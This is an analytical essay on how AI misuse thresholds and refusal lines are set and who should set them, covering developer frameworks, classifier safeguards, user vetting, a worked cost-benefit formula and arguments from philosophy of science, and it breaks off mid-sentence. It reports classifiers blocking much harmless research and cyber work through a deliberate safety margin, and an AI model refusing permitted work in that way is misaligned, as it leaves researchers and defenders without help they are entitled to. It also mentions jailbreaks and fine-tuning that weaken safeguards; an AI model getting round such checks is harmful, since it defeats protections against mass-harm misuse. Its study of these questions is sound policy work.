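# Developer Expertise and Public Competence in Setting AI Misuse Thresholds

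## What a misuse threshold is and who sets it today

A misuse threshold is the point at which the risk of someone deliberately using an AI model to cause mass harm calls for safeguards or refusal. Mass harm here means biological, chemical and nuclear attacks and large cyberattacks. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, set most of these thresholds themselves. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model must have stronger safeguards before its developer uses or releases it. A refusal line separates the requests a released model answers from those it declines or blocks.

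One defence of this arrangement is that only developers understand their models well enough to set thresholds. The question is how far that holds for each judgment involved in setting one, and whether knowing more gives a company the right to decide for everyone else.

### Where the frameworks came from

In 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, proposed that companies write down in advance which abilities would call for new precautions. Anthropic published the first such framework that September, and OpenAI (2023) followed with a first version in December. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined since. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to do so with input from trusted outsiders, including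 their home governments where appropriate. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, and nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds.

Besides ability, a company could measure computation or risk, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the three in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A compute threshold is based on the computation used in training, which is easy to measure. But better algorithms can produce dangerous models with less computation, so the Forum would use compute only as a first filter. A risk threshold caps the probability and size of the harm itself, as aviation regulators do with catastrophic failures per flight hour, but AI has no comparable accident record to estimate from. Capability thresholds became the usual compromise because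 testers can measure an ability more easily than a risk, and ability tracks danger more closely than computation does. Ability is still an indirect measure, since the harm also depends on how people use the model after release.

### One question, from framework to screen

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot to help plan experiments on some trait of a virus. Such work is called "dual-use" because the knowledge it produces could lead to a better vaccine but could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic has published enough about its Claude models to trace what happens to this request.

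Setting a misuse threshold starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm, by what steps, and which steps a model could make easier. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) contains two threat models for chemical and biological weapons, each with its own capability threshold. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use it. It crosses the novel-weapons threshold if it can stand in for the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic suggests that only hundreds of such specialists exist.

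Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers capability tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. For much of the biology testing, Anthropic used an earlier copy without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have made the model score below its actual ability. This is part of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability in a test.

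The results were mixed. Biology experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its uplift, meaning how much it raises a person's chance of causing harm beyond what other available means allow. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it provides the insight of a world-leading specialist. On a virology test that includes images, the model scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. In a separate exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'.

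Someone has to judge whether such results mean that a model passes a threshold. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passes the known-weapons threshold, and treats the model as if it does. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of the novel-weapons threshold because the model's original ideas were weak, its strategic judgment was poor, and it made errors that take real expertise to catch.

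When Anthropic treats the known-weapons threshold as passed, it applies a set of safeguards. Separate programs called classifiers read requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to answer what its safeguards should block), gathers intelligence on likely attackers, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft.

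The classifiers need a refusal line to enforce, and the researcher's question may cross it. Fable 5.1, the version open to everyone, has safeguards that restrict dual-use research biology. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had cut the biology blocks on the previous model by about 85% because they were catching too much harmless work, as *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August. Anthropic kept the bar on dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the researcher's experiments would probably fall.

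Even then, the researcher might well get a weaker answer rather than a refusal. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer flagged queries. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

### Why the threshold and the refusal line are different decisions

A company usually decides before release whether a model as a whole has passed a capability threshold. The refusal line sorts individual requests, and a classifier applies it to each one. Where a company draws that line doesn't always follow from the threshold decision. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the novel-weapons threshold but still restricted dual-use biology in the public version. In August it moved the refusal line on a model that was already in use. A company can also add safeguards before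 deciding whether a model has passed the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter protections without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preparing these protections in anticipation of more capable models.

In cybersecurity the gap is wider still. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold at all, yet Fable 5 launched with a detailed refusal line for cyber requests. In a post on those safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

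- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotage of power and water systems. The classifiers should block all of these.
- High-risk dual use, such as breaking into a system to test its defences. Security professionals do this daily, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests and still blocks a large fraction.
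- Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws or managing software updates, which should go through.

The blocks on low-risk and harmless requests are partly deliberate. Anthropic uses what it calls a "safety margin", which requires a request to look very clearly safe so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company can widen or narrow this margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Capability tests can help with that choice but can't determine the right width, because it depends on how many defenders one is willing to turn away to stop an attacker.

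### Responses short of refusal

A developer that does not want to give a full answer to everyone has several options besides refusing, and can combine them.

A developer can answer a request and still monitor it. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, Anthropic's classifiers lead to a cyber request being allowed, monitored or blocked. Monitoring can also happen after the answer is sent. Under plans from October 2024, still on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), a small, inexpensive model would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model for closer analysis. A separate procedure would deal with newly discovered jailbreaks, with human reviewers for the hard cases.

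It can hand the question to a weaker model, as with Fable 5.

A misuse threshold can take the user's identity into account. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, requires identity checks for access to advanced offensive cyber abilities once a model reaches a set level of skill.

A developer can also vet users and loosen the safeguards for those who pass. Organisations can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for the life sciences and one for cybersecurity, which Anthropic had recently expanded when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense, a programme for trusted developers who are building defences against pandemics (*Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*). A request to break into a network can read the same whether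 it comes from a hired tester or a thief. Vetting helps distinguish them by supplying information a classifier often lacks about who is asking and with whose permission. For the virus researcher, vetting is the most likely route to a full answer.

### The current thresholds

Anthropic's policy is now in its ninth version since 2023. OpenAI's thresholds come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, which the company was still applying in August 2026. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, quotes the cyber threshold. Google DeepMind's wording comes from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which METR quoted in December 2025.

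| Developer | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training in producing known weapons; replacing scarce specialists in developing new ones | No threshold in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*; a separate legal-compliance framework has tiers for cyber offence |
| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. "Critical": enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle without human intervention | "High": removing the bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. "Critical", as defined for every category: a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe threat without precedent |
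| Google DeepMind, as quoted by METR | Enough uplift to actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Cyber is among the covered risks; the general rule sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model needs to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route |

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models it rates "High", and during development as well for those it rates "Critical". On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on its own tests and expert assessments.

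The biology thresholds measure a model's help against different baselines, though they otherwise look similar. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. For its novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests a world with nothing better than the best AI models of 2023. Help that a 2023 chatbot could already give would therefore count as uplift under Google DeepMind's wording but not under Anthropic's.

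All three baselines stay fixed as technology advances. Anthropic used a moving baseline for Fable 5's cyber refusal line, aiming to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models could not find. Anthropic relaxed the line for Fable 5.1 and lets all users search source code for flaws. It also proposed a moving baseline for grading jailbreaks, and illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw, even though the model would have done the same thing. A competitor's release can therefore loosen a line that uses a moving baseline.

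The wording changes often. In 2025 Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerned help for moderately resourced state programmes, and it also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold again in May 2026. Version 3.0 of its policy, released that February, had already changed what a threshold commits the company to. Anthropic now separates its own plans from the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. It does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone, arguing that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

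### Who decides

Company officers make most of these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and a body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, an internal safety group approves the threat models. Refusal lines go through a less formal process. Anthropic describes its cyber line in a blog post, invites comments by email and warns that the classifiers may change.

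Outsiders learn much of this from the companies' own accounts. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the policy's new public risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Governments have begun to require thresholds without specifying where to set them. Large developers must publish how they define and assess thresholds under California's SB 53, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must define measurable tiers of risk. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary. OpenAI also has a separate document for such duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently from its *Preparedness Framework*. The United States has gone further on cyber, where federal agencies acting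 under Executive Order 14409 judge whether a model has passed their own classified threshold.

Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties, rather than the companies themselves, eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.

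## The case for leaving it to developers, and the four judgments inside a threshold

Until third parties take on that role, developers' main claim to it is that they know their models best. In its strongest form the argument runs:

1. A good misuse threshold depends on detailed knowledge of what a model can do and how its safeguards behave.
2. Only the developer has that knowledge.
3. The knowledge goes out of date too quickly for the developer to hand it to anyone else in time.
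4. So developers should set the thresholds.

Someone has to draw the line, and anyone who knows the model less well than its developer will make more mistakes in both directions, helping some attackers and turning away some vaccine researchers. This argument doesn't require companies to be selfless, or even unusually careful. A defender could point to Anthropic's loosening of its biology blocks in August 2026. A regulator who couldn't see the blocked requests might have taken much longer to recognize the need for that change.

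SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, illustrates the problem with speed. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better when given more time to reason. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but would almost certainly have escaped the bill, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025).

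That was a compute threshold, the kind that goes out of date fastest. But Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would work much better. Researchers disagree about how to measure those abilities, and a company could stay outside the law by not looking for them. A company's own capability thresholds can also tempt it not to look, since crossing one commits it to paying for safeguards.

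### Who has held this view

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the argument bluntly on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023. He said he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries" because "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible". Reports differ slightly on the wording of his best-known line. Al-Sibai's *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate* gives it as "There's no one in the government who could get it right", while Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* has "no one in government who can". The programme's own post, which Fortune (2023) reproduced, contains only the remark about non-industry people. Hetzner's *Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to Big Tech* (2023) reports that Schmidt also complained that early regulation is "always written in a restrictive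 way" and wanted an agreement among the "key players" instead.

The industry was divided. Two days after the broadcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke those licences. The request may have served OpenAI's interests, since, as Brookings pointed out, licences tend to protect the companies that already hold them.

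Schmidt hasn't always held this view. Discussing the book he wrote with Henry Kissinger, he told GZERO Media that the only solution they could propose was to involve "people beyond computer scientists". The precedent was nuclear deterrence, which physicists worked out with historians, economists and other social scientists. Axios reported his view that the guardrails companies add to their products "aren't enough" against abilities that could endanger humanity. At an event hosted by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, he worried about people using AI to make deadly pathogens and called for strong monitoring and regulatory frameworks.

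In 2025 and 2026, prominent writers still defended the premises but seldom drew Schmidt's conclusion. Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan wrote of the government's "dearth of technical expertise". They expected the public to keep depending on developers for knowledge of the risks, even with regulation and far more independent testing, and conceded that this "may be disturbing". Yet they wanted a law covering companies that spend heavily on AI research (for example, $1 billion a year). One of its main purposes would be to help the government and the public learn what developers know.

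Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used the premise about expertise as a warning. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies themselves as a risk, partly because they "have the greatest expertise on how to use those models". That June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. The comparison matches the premise about speed, but Anthropic proposed binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

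Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley law professor, comes closer to Schmidt in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. He argues that companies built working systems of AI governance before any legislature did, and that the European Union's AI Act copied them "almost intact". His objection to a federal agency is about presidential control and has little to do with expertise. He writes that since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, every agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president, so an AI regulator would too. He also thinks company governance lacks credibility because nobody independent checks it, and he wants outside standards and auditors.

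Schmidt's agreement among key players now exists in some form. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83* that six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026. Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would therefore keep a self-regulatory framework. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions open. Even this accord gives outsiders a role, since the companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

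Critics have mostly attacked the companies' motives. Brookings likened self-regulation to the last 20 years of social media, when platforms wrote their own rules and the public suffered invasions of privacy and widespread misinformation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. These are good reasons to distrust a company's judgment, but a defender of self-regulation can accept them and still argue that a disinterested regulator would set the threshold in the wrong place.

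An opinion article on Fox News accuses Schmidt of trusting regulators too much. It argues that regulators can't plan well because no small group can take in everything that engineers, users and entrepreneurs collectively know. But the safety staff of a frontier developer are a small group too, so if the relevant knowledge is that widely scattered, the second premise is false.

### Four judgments

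The argument also assumes that knowing the model is enough to know where to set the threshold. Setting a threshold takes at least four judgments, and they require different kinds of expertise.

The developer's case looks best on the question of **what the model can do**. Testing ability takes machine-learning engineers skilled in elicitation, and the developer can test versions that nobody else has. But it still needs help interpreting the results. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. A model might score well because it memorised the answers during training. Even a model that has the ability might not help a user who doesn't know how to elicit or apply it. Engineers can look for memorisation, but only people who have worked in a laboratory can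 judge whether a correct answer would help a novice make progress.

**How much uplift that gives an attacker.** Uplift depends on who the attackers are, what they want, what they already know and what else they could use. Intelligence analysts, criminal investigators and biosecurity specialists study those things, and AI engineers generally don't. Two American non-profits, CDT and Data & Society, made this point in 2024 in comments on draft US government guidance about misuse. They added that the damage also depends on how well society can withstand an attack, which epidemiologists and public health officials study. They also warned that too narrow a group of specialists could miss risks. For example, a team made up only of people who study how to enhance pathogens might never ask whether a model could spread disinformation during an outbreak. Developers already consult outside specialists.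 According to Gadinis, DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts in biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights before releasing AlphaFold, its protein-structure system.

**Judging how well the safeguards hold** takes security engineers and people who are good at breaking things. The developer knows how its classifiers work and can see what they block, but it can't list every trick an outsider might think of. Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. Safeguards can also weaken when customers modify the model. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, and CDT and Data & Society cite research in which even harmless-looking data weakened the safeguards. The developer therefore learns little about a fine-tuned copy by testing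 the original model.

**How much risk to accept to preserve legitimate use.** No test of a model can answer this. SB 1047 defined the harms it aimed to prevent as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes those figures from Politico, which noted that they mirror California's later law, SB 53. The threshold for financial damage is double SB 1047's, and no finding about AI models could show that $1 billion was right and $500 million wrong.

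Schuett and colleagues list four ways to make this last judgment less arbitrary: borrowing risk limits from other industries, weighing harms against benefits, surveying people, and looking at the risks people already accept. Developers have no special skill in any of these, and the point of a survey is to ask people who have never seen a capability test. In 2024, CDT and Data & Society found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contained no detailed discussion of how to weigh risks, benefits and costs. They wanted companies to publish that reasoning along with the resulting threshold.

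### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the judgments combine. All the figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Take a class of similar requests, such as questions about growing a certain kind of virus. A share m of them comes from malicious users. Each answer to a legitimate user is worth b. Each answer to a malicious user adds a chance u of a catastrophe that would do harm H. An average answer then brings a benefit of (1 − m) × b and an expected harm of m × u × H. Answering is worthwhile as long as the benefit is larger, which works out as:

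m < b / (b + uH)

Suppose answering a legitimate request is worth $20, answering a malicious one adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and the catastrophe would cost $10 billion. Answering a malicious request then has an expected cost of $10,000, which equals the value of answering 500 legitimate ones. The developer should answer as long as fewer than about one request in 500 is malicious.

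A biologist might object that the developer has underestimated the uplift and that the true chance is one in 100,000. A citizen might accept the developer's estimate but object that society should count a catastrophe as ten times worse than its cost in dollars, because it would harm people who never agreed to the risk.

| | Added chance of catastrophe (u) | Harm as weighted (H) | Highest acceptable malicious share |
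|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 billion | about 0.2% |
| Biologist | 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | about 0.02% |
| Citizen | 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 billion | about 0.02% |

If one request in 1,000 is malicious, the developer would answer and both critics would refuse. The critics move the threshold by the same amount, because u and H affect it only through their product. Better evidence could in principle settle the dispute with the biologist, but further tests wouldn't answer the citizen, who already agrees with the developer about the model.

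Even u depends on the attacker's skill and alternatives as well as the model's ability, and safeguards lower it when they stop some malicious requests. The malicious share depends on the users, and the developer can estimate it from its traffic, though attackers have a strong incentive to pose as students. The $20 is partly a judgment about how much other people's research is worth. CDT and Data & Society worry that developers will overestimate such benefits when they want to justify a release.

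The formula leaves out a good deal. It covers one request at a time, but someone planning an attack might need a hundred answers, each harmless alone. It holds the malicious share fixed, although attackers will reword their questions to fit whatever class the developer allows. It also leaves out the possibility that a legitimate answer might prevent a catastrophe, by speeding up a vaccine or closing a security hole, which would make b much larger than $20 for some users.

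It also offers only two choices, answering everyone or refusing everyone, whereas a real classifier sorts requests, though imperfectly. Suppose one blocks 90% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate ones. With the developer's original figures, using it is worthwhile once more than about one request in 9,000 is malicious, while refusing everyone is justified only above one in 500. So a better classifier can change the right policy even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. Vetting users can change it too, by lowering the malicious share among those who get full answers.

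The formula's most contentious omission is any aversion to large losses. At the developer's limit, a million malicious answers would come with 500 million legitimate ones worth $10 billion. The malicious answers would carry roughly a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. The formula treats this as an even trade, but people can argue for or against it without knowing how the model works. Many would turn it down, particularly if the $10 billion went to the company and its customers while the catastrophe could strike anyone. Others would reply that people accept risks from useful technologies all the time, and that refusing 500 million useful answers also does harm, which is easier to overlook because no one reports it.

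### Can experts report the facts and leave the values to others?

The calculation seems to split neatly into two jobs, with developers estimating u and the public, or its representatives, deciding how much weight to give H. Philosophers of science have argued for seventy years about whether experts can separate facts from values this way.

In "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't do their work without making value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We'd want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be,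 before the first atomic test, that they wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis and the need to weigh the consequences of each error.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it. Jeffrey pointed out that a scientist who tests a batch of polio vaccine can't know how serious a mistake would be, because that depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for animals. The same probability can inform both decisions. On this view, an AI developer would report, for example, a 10% chance that its model gives novices significant help with a known weapon, and someone else would decide whether 10% was too high.

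Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that a scientist who says a hypothesis is 10% probable is accepting a second hypothesis, that the evidence supports the first to that degree, and still has to decide when the evidence for the second is good enough. Jeffrey thought this was a confusion, since a person can have a degree of confidence in something without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. Jeffrey seems to be right about the logic. But in practice experts have to produce the number somehow, and the more damaging objection concerns how they do it.

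Heather Douglas set out that objection in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), using studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Different pathologists had examined the same slides of rat livers over the years and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist had to decide whether to call them cancerous. Calling too many cancerous would lead to needless regulation, and calling too few would leave people exposed. Any probability a scientist later calculated from the counts would reflect those choices, and a policymaker who received only the final figure couldn't remove their effect.

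Capability tests are full of borderline cases. Someone has to decide how many days to spend on elicitation before accepting that a model can't do a task, whether an otherwise good plan with one serious error counts as a success, and whether to compare the model with professors or graduate students. Each choice makes one kind of mistake more likely and the other less likely, and changes the probability that a developer would report under Jeffrey's scheme. The people who make these choices usually work for the company that wants to release the model. CDT and Data & Society warn that such staff have strong incentives to read ambiguous results as low risk, and that even well-intentioned staff may do so without noticing.

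A defender of Jeffrey could answer that the pathologists should report their doubts about each slide and carry them through to the final figure. Gregor Betz argued similarly in 2013 that scientists can stay neutral by hedging their claims until nobody could reasonably dispute them. That works when the hedged claim is still useful. In the worked example, suppose the only indisputable statement about u was that it lay between one in a billion and one in a thousand. The acceptable malicious share could then be anywhere from 67% down to 0.0002%. A developer couldn't set a refusal line from so wide a range, and somebody would have to use judgment to narrow it.

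A weaker form of Jeffrey's proposal still works. Developers can publish their borderline choices and say which way they decided each one. Outsiders can tell them in advance which kind of mistake to avoid, so the value judgments that remain in the measurements need not be the developer's own.

### When a company cannot rule out danger

Some companies already tell their testers, at least in part, how to decide when the evidence is uncertain. OpenAI's announcement about Astra and Anthropic's stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 were both based on uncertainty about danger. If the rule had required proof of danger, neither company would have acted on the same evidence.

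Which rule to use is a value judgment of the kind Rudner described. Testing can't reduce the chance of danger to zero, so "ruled out" has to mean that the chance is below some figure, which the phrase doesn't specify. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be 99 times as bad as putting needless safeguards on a harmless one, it makes sense to add safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. If it would be only nine times as bad, the cut-off is 10%. Two testers who agreed that the chance was 5% could therefore disagree about whether their company had ruled out the danger, because they weighed the two errors differently. The word "cannot" wouldn't show that this was the source of their disagreement.

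Under this rule, safeguards stay in place until danger is ruled out, so a company that wants to remove them has to test properly. If safeguards instead required proof of danger, a careless test would work in the company's favour because it would be less likely to find anything. The rule therefore partly addresses Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that companies will be tempted not to look. But legitimate users lose access while the doubt lasts, and a company that also decides when danger has been ruled out still has a reason to decide too soon.

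Someone outside the company could set the cut-off. Schuett and colleagues would use a limit on risk mainly to help choose capability thresholds, because risk is so hard to estimate. An outside body might then say how much risk is tolerable, while specialists worked out which test results would suggest that a model had exceeded that limit. The specialists' work again depends on threat models and borderline choices, so the outside body would have to be able to follow their reasoning.

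It also could not set the limit once and leave the rest to the developer. How much risk is worth accepting depends partly on what the model turns out to be good for and what the safeguards cost. CDT and Data & Society made this point when they objected to guidance that seemed to fix the acceptable level of risk before anyone had built the model. Whoever sets the limit will need the developer's findings as they come in, and enough skill to question them.

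## What developers know about their models, and how reliably

Developers learn the most about a model through work that outsiders can't do, or can do only with the company's permission. This gives them better evidence than anyone else has on some questions, but they can still examine the wrong things or misread what they find.

### What a developer can do with its own model

Refusals can hide most of what a public model can do. Suppose a model could solve 80% of a set of virology problems but refuses 90% of them. Someone testing the public version would record a score of about 8%. The developer can run the same problems on a "helpful-only" version, a copy without refusal training, and record the 80%. In its tests of the 5.1 models, Anthropic used Mythos to measure underlying ability and Fable to measure what ordinary users would get.

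Developers also save copies of a model at intervals during training and can test each one. Comparing the results shows roughly when an ability appeared and how fast it is growing, while there is still time to prepare safeguards. Outsiders usually see only the finished model. But a company may test one copy and release another, as Anthropic did in much of its biology testing for Mythos 5.1.

Elicitation takes time and money as well as access. Before Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days of remote access to test it, and used five tasks. METR was studying whether the model would speed up AI research, and did not intend its summary to verify compliance with any particular threshold. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. A developer can test for as long as its release schedule allows, connect the model to specialist software,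 pay experts to work with it, and rerun a test when the result looks odd. The extra effort matters because cheap tests understate what models can do, as the UK AI Security Institute has found.

Once people are using a model, the developer can see what they ask and identify users whom no capability test would reveal. Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

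But developers can't tell from logs what a user intends. In a post on Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a classifier might have flagged their questions as dangerous. A skilled attacker can also make dangerous work look like ordinary research. To show that such attackers exist, Anthropic cited a 2026 assessment in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

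Finally, a developer can change one thing and measure the difference. Constantin reported an 85% cut in Fable 5's biology blocks. Calculating a figure like that requires the old classifier, the new one, and a realistic set of requests to compare them on, and outsiders have access only to the classifier running at the time.

### What Moonshot gave up

Developers can use the same kind of comparison to measure the effect of changing the training data. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse, and released the model on 23 October 2026. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

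Only Moonshot could supply the 90.5% figure, because only Moonshot could test the model as it would have been with the material left in. An outsider could have tested the old and new models, and from the jump from 33% to 81% alone could reasonably have concluded that Moonshot had taken no precautions.

Knowing how much the safeguard lowered the model's score doesn't settle whether it was worthwhile. The share of the test that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model remained far better at hacking than its predecessor. Security professionals and attackers lost the use of some of the same skills, and a single score can't show which group lost more. Moonshot's advantage in knowledge may also be temporary. It published the model's weights on 4 November, so other people can train the model further and perhaps restore some of what Moonshot removed. Moonshot can't read the logs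 of people who run the model on their own machines.

Anthropic seems to have made a similar choice with Claude Opus 5. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed its system card in *Claude Opus 5* and attributed the model's relative weakness in cyber offence and biology partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training.

### How Anthropic reached its biology verdicts

In 2025 much of Anthropic's evidence about biological weapons came from scored tests. For Claude Opus 4, these included knowledge questions, virology problems with and without images, and trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon. Later models reached the top of many such tests, which could then no longer measure improvement. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes how Anthropic began in February 2026 to put less weight on yes-or-no tests and more on an overall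 judgment of risk.

Anthropic still runs automated tests for its novel-weapons threshold. For Mythos 5.1, these included designing RNA sequences and predicting how well the protein shell of AAV, a harmless virus used in gene therapy, would package DNA. Neither test directly measures whether a model can substitute for a world-leading specialist, which is the criterion for crossing the threshold.

In the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, published on 22 September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having passed the known-weapons threshold but not the novel-weapons one. It based this mostly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5's results differed only modestly, and it hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same biology safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

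When a developer judges a model by comparing it with an earlier one, the judgment is only as reliable as the one made about the earlier model. Anthropic had been unsure about both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5. In the Mythos 5 system card, it called its conclusion on novel weapons "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If Mythos 5 was already near the threshold, a series of modest improvements could push a later model over it, even if no single improvement looked decisive.

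Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Part of the evidence was an exercise in which people worked with the model on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

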